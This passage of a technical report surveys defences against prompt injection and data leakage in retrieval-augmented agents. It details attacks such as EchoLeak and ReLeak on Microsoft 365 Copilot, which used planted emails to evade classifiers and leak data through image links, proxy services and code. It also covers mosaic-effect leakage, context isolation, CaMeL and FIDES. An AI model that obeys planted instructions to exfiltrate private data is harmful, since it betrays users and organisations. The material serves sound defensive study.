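Even 70% per step is optimistic. RobustRAG reached about that level on multiple-choice questions, but its best result on open-ended questions, such as naming a pump's maker, was 38%. Three independent steps at 38% would leave about 5% of questions certified throughout. The system might answer many more correctly under attack, but without a guarantee.

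This composition is an argument that nobody appears to have tested. Luo and colleagues, whose review includes work up to September 2026, note that existing guarantees cover only a single round of retrieval, and they list guarantees for multi-hop retrieval among the open problems.

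## Private data leaving through queries, links and tools

A system can answer every question correctly and still leak private data. Voting among passages doesn't prevent this, because a planted passage may be meant to steal the user's files without changing the answer.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make data theft possible: the system can access private data, it processes text that an attacker wrote, and it has a way to send data out. An assistant that searches both a company's files and its incoming email puts the private data and the attacker's text into the same prompt. Whether the attacker can steal anything then depends on how the assistant can send data out.

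### The ways out

Every query to an outside search service leaves the company. As Luo and colleagues point out, search providers and people who monitor the network can see all of an agent's queries. An attacker who has only planted a web page usually can't see them, so would gain little by telling the agent to put a password into a query.

Web addresses are more useful to an attacker because they can carry extra text after the name of the page, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. If a planted passage gets the model to write a link to the attacker's site with a secret in the address, the attacker's server receives the secret when the user clicks. Images are worse because the browser requests them automatically when it displays the answer. Security researchers call an attack that needs no action from the victim "zero-click".

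Data can also leave through an agent's tools. In the email experiment by Chang and colleagues, it left through a script that the agent ran. Research agents can also leak data by opening web pages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT Deep Research when connected to a Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might not record it.

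### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security reported a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mailbox, files and chats before answering. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker only had to send the victim an email from any address.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted commands before they reached the model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The email got past the classifier because its instructions were addressed to the human reader and never mentioned AI.

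The attacker also didn't know what the victim would ask, so the email was long, with sections on common workplace subjects such as leave and staff induction. Each section repeated the instructions. Once split into chunks, the email could match many different questions. Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked, but it returned the email for questions on various topics.

Once in the prompt, the instructions directed the model to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. For Ravia, the boundary that failed was the one that should have stopped text from outside the organisation from controlling what the model did with data from inside it.

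Two more controls were meant to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some alternative ways of writing a link or an image. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. But one of those sites belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that fetched other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

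Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### Slack AI in 2024 and ReLeak in 2026

Slack AI had a similar weakness a year earlier. It answered questions using public channels, uploaded documents and the private channels that the user could read (Willison, 2024). PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed that a command posted in a public channel could make Slack AI collect data from private channels closed to the attacker. In the example, Slack AI put a private API key (a password for software) into a link, which exposed the key only if the user clicked it. The attacker also had to belong to the same Slack workspace. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches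 Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. All three attacks began with an email that the victim never had to open, but they used different exits, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

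- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it to the attacker's server when the browser loaded the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran Python code that broke through the network restrictions on its sandbox and sent the data out directly.

Microsoft fixed the code exit in September and the other two in November.

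| | Slack AI, 2024 | EchoLeak, 2025 | ReLeak, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could plant the text | A member of the workspace | Anyone able to email the victim | Anyone able to email the victim |
| Way out | Link | Image | Image, saved file or code |
| Did the user have to click? | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft's classifier blocked none of the ReLeak attacks. The EchoLeak fix had evidently removed some ways for data to leave without stopping the model from following instructions in an email. Copilot's newer abilities to write files and run code then created new ones.

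### Demonstrated flaws and known thefts

Researchers demonstrated all these attacks, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and Cato knows of none for ReLeak. There is also no publicly known campaign using ShadowLeak against victims.

This is only moderately reassuring, because a customer would struggle to notice a theft that went through the provider's servers, and the EchoLeak email could also contain instructions for Copilot not to cite the message. The provider is better placed to look for thefts, but it has an interest in not finding any.

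Attackers are trying related methods. The security firm CrowdStrike recorded malicious prompts in legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, according to the Taiwanese news report *提示注入攻擊威脅企業 AI 代理與 RAG 管道 設計缺陷成駭客目標* (商傳媒, 2026). That figure covers malicious prompts in general, so we can't tell from it how many attacks stole data through retrieval.

### How splitting a question can reveal a secret

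Private data can also leak when nobody has planted anything. If a system searches private files and then uses what it finds to search the web, its queries may reveal the contents of the files.

Suppose Corvane, the maker of the Norvik heart pump, is secretly negotiating its sale to Halden Medical. A Corvane manager asks an assistant which authorities would have to approve the deal. The assistant splits the question into four searches.

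| Search | Where it goes | What an observer of the web queries learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the proposed buyer? | Private files | Nothing |
| Where is Halden Medical based? | Web | Someone is interested in Halden |
| When does Norway review company mergers? | Web | The interest may involve a merger |
| What are the market shares of heart pump makers? | Web | The merger may involve heart pumps |

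None of these web queries mentions Corvane or a sale, and a student could have sent any one of them. Together, though, they suggest that Halden is about to merge with a heart pump maker. If the search provider knows that the queries came from Corvane's account, it can guess that Corvane is that company.

This is called the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a benchmark of 1,001 multi-hop question chains about three fictional companies. Most chains mix private documents with public web pages. A second model acts as the observer and receives the agent's web queries in order, but none of the private documents, private searches or answers.

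The benchmark measures whether the observer can work out what the agent is researching, answer specific questions about the private documents, or state true facts about them without being given a question. The main leakage score is the share of chains in which the observer recovers at least part of a private fact, with or without a question.

Private data leaked in 34.0% of chains when the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from 2025. Warning the model about the risk reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because it searched the web less. The effect of such a warning ranged from large to almost none across the six models tested.

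Training the model to answer better also increased leakage, to 51.8%. The share of chains it answered correctly throughout rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it sent an average of 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to analyze.

These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because Gurung and colleagues built the benchmark to favour web questions likely to lead an agent to put a private answer into its query. Their observer also sees every query from one task, with no one else's queries mixed in.

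### Training an agent to reveal less

Gurung and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty for revealing queries. A small classifier estimates the probability $P$ that a set of queries leaks private information. For each new batch of queries $w_i$, the training software calculates two costs:

$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\ P(w_i) - 0.5)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\big(0,\ P(W_i) - \max(P(W_i \setminus w_i),\ 0.5)\big)$$

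Here $W_i$ is the new batch of queries plus recent earlier batches, and $W_i \setminus w_i$ is the earlier batches alone. The larger of the two costs is subtracted from the model's reward. For example, if the new batch scores 0.2 alone, the earlier queries score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.9, the direct cost is 0 but the mosaic cost is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4.

With this penalty, leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model answered 58.1% of chains correctly, only 1.2 percentage points fewer than with training for accuracy alone. It sent 5.1 web queries per chain, more than before any training, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. Using only the direct cost left leakage at 15.1%, so judging queries together helps.

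In 24% of chains, the observer could still work out the research question, which would be enough to expose Corvane's sale. On a sample of 100 chains, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3%, compared with 7.3% for the observer used in the main tests.

The method reduces accuracy only slightly, but it requires retraining the agent, which most customers of a commercial model can't do. Gurung and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The benchmark contains no attackers, so it doesn't show whether the trained agent would resist a planted command to reveal more.

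### Closing the exits

The cleanest remedy is to search public and private sources separately. The system first searches the web using only the user's question, then disconnects from the web and searches the private files. Its web queries can't reveal anything from those files because it hasn't read them yet, though the user's question may itself contain a secret. The system must also stay disconnected for follow-up questions, unless it clears its memory first.

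This works when the two parts of a question are independent. In an example from Gurung and colleagues, an agent asked how a grocery company could benefit from a food-safety regulation can look up the regulation without knowing anything private. It doesn't work for Corvane, because the assistant has to read the private files before it knows which company to look up. Separation also doesn't stop data from leaving through links in the answer. An attacker can plant a web page with instructions to write a link containing whatever the model finds in the private files, and those instructions can stay in memory during the private phase.

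Developers therefore need to control links and images as well. Blocking automatic image loading would have stopped EchoLeak's zero-click version, but an attacker could still try to get the user to click a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon prevented this in its Q assistant by no longer displaying any links, which is inconvenient for users who want to check sources. As a compromise, the software can build the citations from its own record of retrieved pages, so that the model never writes an address.

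A list of approved destinations can still let data out if it includes a site that will fetch any address on request. Such a site shouldn't be on the list, however trustworthy its owner. EchoLeak sent data out through Teams, and one of the ReLeak attacks used Bing. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft patched in June 2026, also used Bing, though it began with a malicious link rather than a retrieved passage.

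Research agents can't use a short list of approved addresses because they have to open pages nobody has reviewed in advance. They could instead open only the exact addresses that the search engine returned, which would prevent the model from adding a secret to an address. The choice of page would still leak a little information. If an attacker owns $n$ of the pages on offer, each visit can reveal up to $\log_2 n$ bits. With 32 pages that is 5 bits, enough for one letter, so the software should also limit visits to unfamiliar sites. With formal tracking of data flows, the software could apply such limits only after the agent has read something private.

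Limits on the queries themselves are harder to set. A maximum length would stop an agent from pasting a whole document into a search, but it would let through a two-word name like "Halden Medical". Gurung and colleagues tried removing every named entity from web queries. Combined with their training, this reduced leakage to 1.1%, but the share of chains answered correctly fell to 52.6%. For Corvane, the filter would delete the buyer's name and make the second search useless. The assistant could ask the manager before sending that query, or look Halden up in a copy of public company records stored on Corvane's own servers, so that no outside search provider would see the query.

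## Answering each sub-question in isolation

A planted passage can do more damage if it stays in the model's input after the step that retrieved it. Developers can prevent this by answering each sub-question in a new model call that starts without any text from earlier steps. The call receives one sub-question and the passages retrieved for it, and sends only a short answer to the planner. Kang and Li's system works this way. RobustRAG applies a similar idea within a single search by keeping the passages separate.

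### What a planted page can reach

Suppose a planted page contains the false claim that Halden Medical makes the Norvik heart pump, and an instruction to end the final answer with a warning about Corvane, the real maker. The table shows what the page adds to the model's input at each step if the model accepts the claim.

| Step | Shared context | Isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Name the maker | The whole page | The whole page |
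| Write the query about the founder | The whole page | "Halden Medical" |
| Name the founder | The whole page | "Halden Medical" |
| Write the query about the birthplace | The whole page | The wrong company and its founder |
| Name the birthplace | The whole page | The wrong founder |
| Write the final answer | The whole page | Three short answers |

With a shared context, the command is still in the input when the model writes the final answer, whereas with isolated contexts only the first call processes it. If that call can return only a company name, the warning about Corvane can't reach the user. Isolation doesn't block the false name, so both systems answer "Bergen" instead of "Lyon".

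Isolation should also hinder some attacks that steer the search. The bait in KidnapRAG recommends searching for an invented term, but an isolated planner would receive that term only if an earlier call returned it as an answer. Agenda seeding would be harder to stop, because a planner comparing heart pumps might well generate a sub-question about which measures matter, and the attacker's invented measure would be a natural answer.

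### Shared and isolated contexts under attack

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AgentSys*. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, payments, travel and workplace chat while reading text that contains planted commands.

The first experiment measured how the timing of a command affects an agent that keeps everything it reads. In tasks with four tool calls, commands succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived with the first result, 15% with the second, 6% with the third and 0% with the fourth. The tasks in these groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with a command having another chance to take effect at every later step.

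In Wen and colleagues' own system, the main agent lists the fields to extract, such as a name and an email address, before a tool runs. A short-lived worker then receives the tool's result and fills in those fields without seeing the user's request or the earlier conversation. The full system also has a model that checks the workers' proposed actions and another that removes commands from suspicious text. Wen and colleagues tested the isolation and these checks separately.

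| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Planted commands carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Shared context with checks | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolated contexts | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Isolated contexts with checks | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation without the checks prevented more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about seven percentage points. These results reflect both fresh contexts and shorter answers, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

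Attackers who knew the design tried to make the worker add extra fields to its answer. By rewriting their commands automatically, they raised the attack success rate against the full system from 0.8% to 2.1% overall. In the banking tasks, the rate reached 6.9%. The software accepts any well-formed record, even one with fields that the main agent didn't request. A stricter check could discard the extra fields, but a requested name field could still contain a command after the name.

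*The Framing Gap* (2026) compares the designs by testing whether an attacker can steal a secret from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When the model processed everything in one context, a set of reframed requests on a web page extracted the secret in 21% of trials. Putting the page in a separate input channel didn't help (39%), and neither did SecAlign's training (33%). Isolation was effective when one call chose the actions without seeing the page and another summarised the page without having the secret.

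Both experiments tested commands given to agents with tools. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on multi-hop questions.

### Security as the difficulty of finding a bad input

The theory behind this kind of isolation comes from AI alignment research, where it is called security amplification. It defines a system's security as the difficulty of finding an input that makes the system behave badly. Security amplification aims to combine many calls to a system into a new system that is much harder to attack, then do the same with the new system. Each round has to multiply the difficulty, because adding a fixed amount would take far too many rounds. If finding an attack takes a thousand attempts and each round makes it a thousand times harder, three rounds raise the number of attempts to a trillion.

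The proposed method, meta-execution, never shows the whole input to any copy of the model. A copy receives a question that contains pointers to parts of the input. It can send questions about those parts to other copies, which can split the work again. Only the copies at the lowest level read any of the original text, and each reads a very small piece.

An attacker might have a phrase that makes the model fail whenever it reads it. Under meta-execution, one copy of the model might read a single word, while another handles a message such as "the sentence with this list of words", with a pointer in place of the list. The attacker can no longer just send the phrase, and has to create a situation in which the copies write it themselves. The copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random. This protection doesn't require anyone to know the phrase.

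Isolating sub-questions is a much coarser form of isolation. The call that names the pump's maker reads whole passages, so a magic phrase in one of them would still work on that call. The planner is protected as long as that call's answer doesn't contain the phrase.

A second example is an argument that is more convincing than it should be. Splitting it into words doesn't help, because the system eventually has to judge the argument. Instead, the system can check one step at a time, asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and split any step that might hide a trick. This would fail against an argument that still looked convincing at every level of detail. The proposal's author struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that accepting such an argument would be a mistake.

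False evidence is a simpler problem. A planted story that Corvane sold the pump's design to Halden can be logical but untrue, so checking each step of the reasoning won't expose it.

### When the pieces are simple enough

A more formal version of the theory gives each question $Q$ a complexity

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the chance that a certain random process for generating questions produces $Q$. Rare, elaborate questions therefore have high complexity. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and $k_0$ the complexity below which questions can't be split further. If $k_0 < k_A$, and the system can always split a question above $k_0$ into simpler ones, it can keep splitting until every piece is too simple to be an attack.

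A sub-question is simpler than its parent question only if it leaves out enough information about the parent. "Who makes the Norvik heart pump?" could come from a question about the founder's birthplace, the company's finances or a product recall, so it is hard to tell from the sub-question which one the user asked. The random process produces half of its questions by splitting other questions. If each question has 16 parts, a sub-question is simpler only if the chance of guessing its parent from it is below 1 in 32, which means it must lose about 5 bits of information about the parent.

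The author expected this definition of complexity to need replacing. According to a later note on the original proposal, meta-execution can't work on its own, although the general approach still seemed plausible. One known limitation is that some abilities of people and models don't split well. For example, someone who translates a sentence without ever seeing all of it will translate it badly.

Another objection is that a system can misbehave even when each of its parts behaves well. For example, one call might work out what the user wants and another might find the most effective way to get it. Both tasks are reasonable, but together they can produce a system that pursues a goal in ways nobody would approve of. The author left this problem open.

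Isolation can make the problem worse because no part has enough information to detect it. In the systems studied in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), lead agents split harmful tasks into narrow instructions for specialist agents, which never saw the original task. Chang and colleagues' email experiment may be another example. In that experiment, a group of agents ran the malicious script far more often than a single agent did.

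Similarly, in the Norvik example, the calls that look up the founder and his birthplace do not require checking whether Halden makes the pump.

### Factored decomposition

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests a practical version of this design called factored decomposition. The model writes a list of sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers of others. It answers each sub-question that is ready in a separate call, then inserts the answers into the ones that refer to them. When it has enough information, it answers the original question in a final call, using the list of sub-questions and answers.

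This experiment measured the faithfulness of the model's reasoning, meaning how well the written steps reflect what determined the answer. It used no planted passages and didn't measure resistance to attack. The model shared its base with Claude 1.3, from 2023, and answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
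|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Final answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

The second row is the closest to an attack. Separate contexts reduced the effect of a misleading suggestion, probably because the sub-questions didn't repeat it. The remaining loss may come from the final call, which still includes the user's message. But the misleading text was in the user's question, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle misleading text in retrieved passages.

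The third row means that the written steps matter, which is good for faithfulness. It could be bad for security, because a system that relies more on its intermediate answers will also be more affected by a false one, such as the wrong maker of the Norvik pump.

### The map-reduce pattern

Isolating sub-questions still leaves all the passages from one search in the same context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design. In the "map" stage, a separate model call without any harmful tools processes each document. In the "reduce" stage, ordinary software can combine the results with a method that tolerates a few bad ones, as RobustRAG does. A second model can also combine them if their format can't contain a command.

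In one example, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email the information to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most get itself included among the invoices, which the attacker could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

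The same pattern works for product reviews. Each model call turns one review into marks in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and the software adds them up. A malicious review can give its own product full marks in every category, but can't affect how the system reads reviews of other products. However, someone has to choose the categories in advance, and a buyer unfamiliar with the type of product may miss an important one.

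For the Norvik question, each call could read one page and pick the pump's maker from a list of known companies. The software would then count the answers and send the most common one to the planner. Finding the founder and the birthplace would each require another round of calls.

### How much an answer can carry

The format of an answer limits how much information an attacker can send through it. An answer with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If a model can write $n$ tokens freely from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the limit is $n \log_2 V$ bits.

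| Answer format | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of 200 countries | 7.6 bits |
| One of 10,000 companies | 13.3 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text, vocabulary of 131,072 tokens | 3,400 bits |

The last format has room for a paragraph of instructions. The others allow only answers that the developer wrote in advance. An attacker who takes over the first call can choose between "Corvane" and "Halden Medical" but can't add anything to either name, so a command can't spread to the planner.

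The number of bits an answer can carry is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Changing "France" to "Norway" takes at most 7.6 bits and makes the birthplace wrong. Similarly, a list of permitted actions isn't safe if one of them is deleting a file.

A short limit on free text offers weaker protection than a fixed list, because five tokens can hold a brief command as well as a company's name. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains that checking such text is difficult because software can't determine what a sentence means. The check therefore needs another language model, which the sentence can also influence. Many systems isolate their contexts but still return long texts. The research agent in *CORPGEN* (2026), for instance, works in its own context and sends back a structured report. This keeps clutter out of the main agent's context, but the report still has plenty of room for a planted command.

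Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, limited return values to numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also kept lists of such values short, since a long list of numbers could spell out a message. The success rate of planted commands fell to zero in all three test applications.

| Application and model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
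|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% and 0% | 21.8% and 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | 63.0% and 0% | 90.0% and 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% and 0% | 68.3% and 45.0% |

The restriction did no harm when the useful information fitted into a few numbers or time slots. It did much more harm for bug reports, which are written in ordinary language. Question answering falls between these cases because a country or a date fits a fixed format easily, but the name of a small company's founder probably isn't on any list.

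### False answers through a narrow channel

Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent deception. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) provides the best available evidence on isolation and false evidence. It compares four systems built on GPT-5-mini, using 921 single-fact questions with one planted document each. Some planted documents only stated a false answer, while others also claimed that sources with the correct answer were out of date. The table includes only cases where the system answered the question correctly without an attack and the planted document reached the system.

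| System | Success of a plain false statement | Success when it also discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One search, all passages in one call | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| One call per document, followed by a debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Discrediting other sources greatly helped the attacker in the first two systems but made almost no difference in the third. This fits the idea that a passage can't change how the model reads other passages if each call sees only one. But false answers still got through about 45% of the time. The calls were also isolated only at first, because they read each other's answers in the debate.

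Even without an attack, that system gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions, perhaps partly because Korn's version differed from the original design. The recursive model wrote code to search the text and passed sections of it to further calls, which makes it the closest of the four to meta-execution. The stronger attack succeeded least often against it, but it also had about 2,600 passages to work with, while the single-search system had ten. The extra genuine text may explain much of the difference.

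### The cost in extra calls and lost context

Answering each sub-question in isolation can reduce the amount of text a model processes. If each search returns five passages of 500 tokens, three isolated calls process 7,500 tokens of passages. If the calls instead share a context that keeps all earlier passages, they process 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 tokens, or 15,000 in total. However, a shared system can often reuse its earlier computation, while an isolated call has to process its new context from the beginning. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces the resulting delay by preparing most of that context in advance.

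Checks and retries can add many more tokens. Wen and colleagues' full system used 3.25 million tokens on their benchmark, about four times as many as the undefended agent.

Lost context is harder to fix. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them after failing to get an answer. *AOrchestra* (2026) used 50 general-assistant tasks to compare three ways of briefing sub-agents. Sub-agents given only an instruction missed important details from earlier steps, while those given the full history received too much irrelevant material. Sub-agents did best when a lead agent selected and compressed what each one needed.

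Passing on earlier context can also pass on a planted command. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found that new sub-agents could inherit the main agent's chat history and tool settings. A command in the main agent's context then reaches every sub-agent that copies that context. Deleting the command from the main agent doesn't remove it from sub-agents that are already running. A safer briefing for the Norvik question would contain only the user's original words and the names found so far.

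## Fixing the plan before reading and tracking untrusted data

Even with isolated calls, the planner writes each new query after earlier answers have come in. In a stricter approach, which developers call plan-then-execute, the planner writes every step before the system reads any untrusted text.

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, divide the work between a planner, which lists the steps using only the user's request, and an executor, which carries them out. The executor can be a small model or ordinary software. They recommend giving it only the tools that the current step needs, so that it can't send an email while adding up a bill, even if the next step is to email the total.

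Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and then emailing the result to the boss's address. Someone who can add text to the calendar can change what the email says, but can't add a third step.

The plan for the Norvik question could look like this:

```
maker   = ask("Who makes the Norvik heart pump?")
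founder = ask("Who founded " + maker + "?")
city    = ask("Where was " + founder + " born?")
return city
```

Each `ask` runs one search, and a model answers from the results. A planted page can't make this program run a fourth search, look up an invented product register or open the user's mailbox. It can still set `maker` to Halden Medical, and the program will then return Bergen.

A fixed plan protects only against the actions it rules out. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a user asked an agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop with an option for every tool, and whoever wrote the file could then choose any of them. A research plan with the step "search for whatever the page recommends" would have the same flaw.

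Rigid plans also fail when there is no attack. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plans a particular call to a billing service and, when the call fails, can only repeat it. The Norvik program would have a similar problem if Corvane had two founders or had changed its name.

### One model to plan and another to read

Some model still has to read the pages. In the dual-model design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model that never sees this text makes the plan and can use tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and inserts them where the plan refers to them. The privileged model can therefore have the system search for the founder of `maker` without reading the name stored in that variable.

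Fixing the plan protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass between them, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. The paper also describes branch steering, an attack that uses a false value to trigger a harmful option already in the approved plan. For example, if the Norvik plan searched a Norwegian register for Norwegian companies and a French one for French companies, a planted page could change which register is searched by naming a different maker.

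### Labels and checks

Information-flow control is an older idea from computer security. Software attaches labels to data, updates them whenever it combines data, and checks them before the data goes anywhere sensitive.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual-model design. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) predicts that these checks will hold up better against new kinds of attack text because they depend on the data's origin, not its wording.

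FIDES is a similar system from Microsoft that lets the planner see more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it, and an integrity label, which can list who may have written it. When the software combines $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as follows:

$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

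$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If only Corvane's manager and lawyer may read a memo, only they may read a summary that combines it with a public web page. The summary also counts as partly written by whoever wrote the page. Processing the text with a quarantined model doesn't remove the labels. In *SPA* (2026), a related design, the model's output inherits the restrictions on everything the model read.

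FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data determined it. Information may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for parts of a call, for example by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

When a tool returns data that is less trusted or more secret than what the planner has already seen, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the form of the answer. A policy may then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email, since an attacker can't fit a command into one bit.

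The first rule, if applied strictly to searches, would stop work on the Norvik question after one step, because the second query contains a name from an untrusted page. To avoid that, a developer would have to treat public searches as harmless and rely on the second rule. That rule would prevent the leak in the earlier example of Corvane's secret sale. The name Halden Medical comes from private files that the search provider isn't allowed to read, so the software would block the web search for Halden. The manager's question would go unanswered unless the manager approved the search.

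### What the labels cost

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the 2024 model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of email, banking, travel and chat tasks. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent that reads everything. The completion rates are averages over the four groups of tasks, without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
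| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and hiding data in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks.

The zeros need careful interpretation because Costa and colleagues excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks. These included attacks that changed the text of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Excluding them is reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but in question answering, changing the text may be the attacker's goal.

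*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against agents built on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. CaMeL reduced this to 25.0% using its two models without policy checks, and to 23.1% with its normal checks added. Its strict mode, which also tracks how data affects the choice of steps, reduced it to zero. The researchers had extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer, and they warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. On the open web, a policy that kept all untrusted data out of the answer would also block the data needed to answer the question.

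*Trident* (November 2026), which proposes a rival system, reran both designs on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, what the agent should do depends partly on the text it reads. For example, one task is to deal with whatever a caterer's email asks for. The table shows results under attack with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The last two systems can ask the user to approve an action, and their figures assume the user always agrees.

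| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL's failures on ReplanInject show the problems with fixing a plan before reading untrusted data. It completed 116 of 1,215 runs, which included runs with and without attacks. In 574 runs, the policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the plan required.

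Even with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL completed only 9% of ReplanInject tasks under attack. When the same model had no defence, it resisted every attack on AgentDojo, but 12.9% of attacks on ReplanInject succeeded. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because the latest models resist that benchmark's attacks without a defence. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore now weak evidence that a defence works, and the case for CaMeL and FIDES rests mostly on their design.

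### What a formal analysis found

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses computer-checked proofs to determine which designs leak. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never follows planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. An assistant whose job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass, because the reference agent also reveals the calendar.

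Three of the cases concern the dual-model design. In each, the agent reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, and a quarantined model answers a query about both. Suppose the user is Corvane's manager, the notes may mention the sale to Halden, and the attacker has emailed to ask for a meeting.

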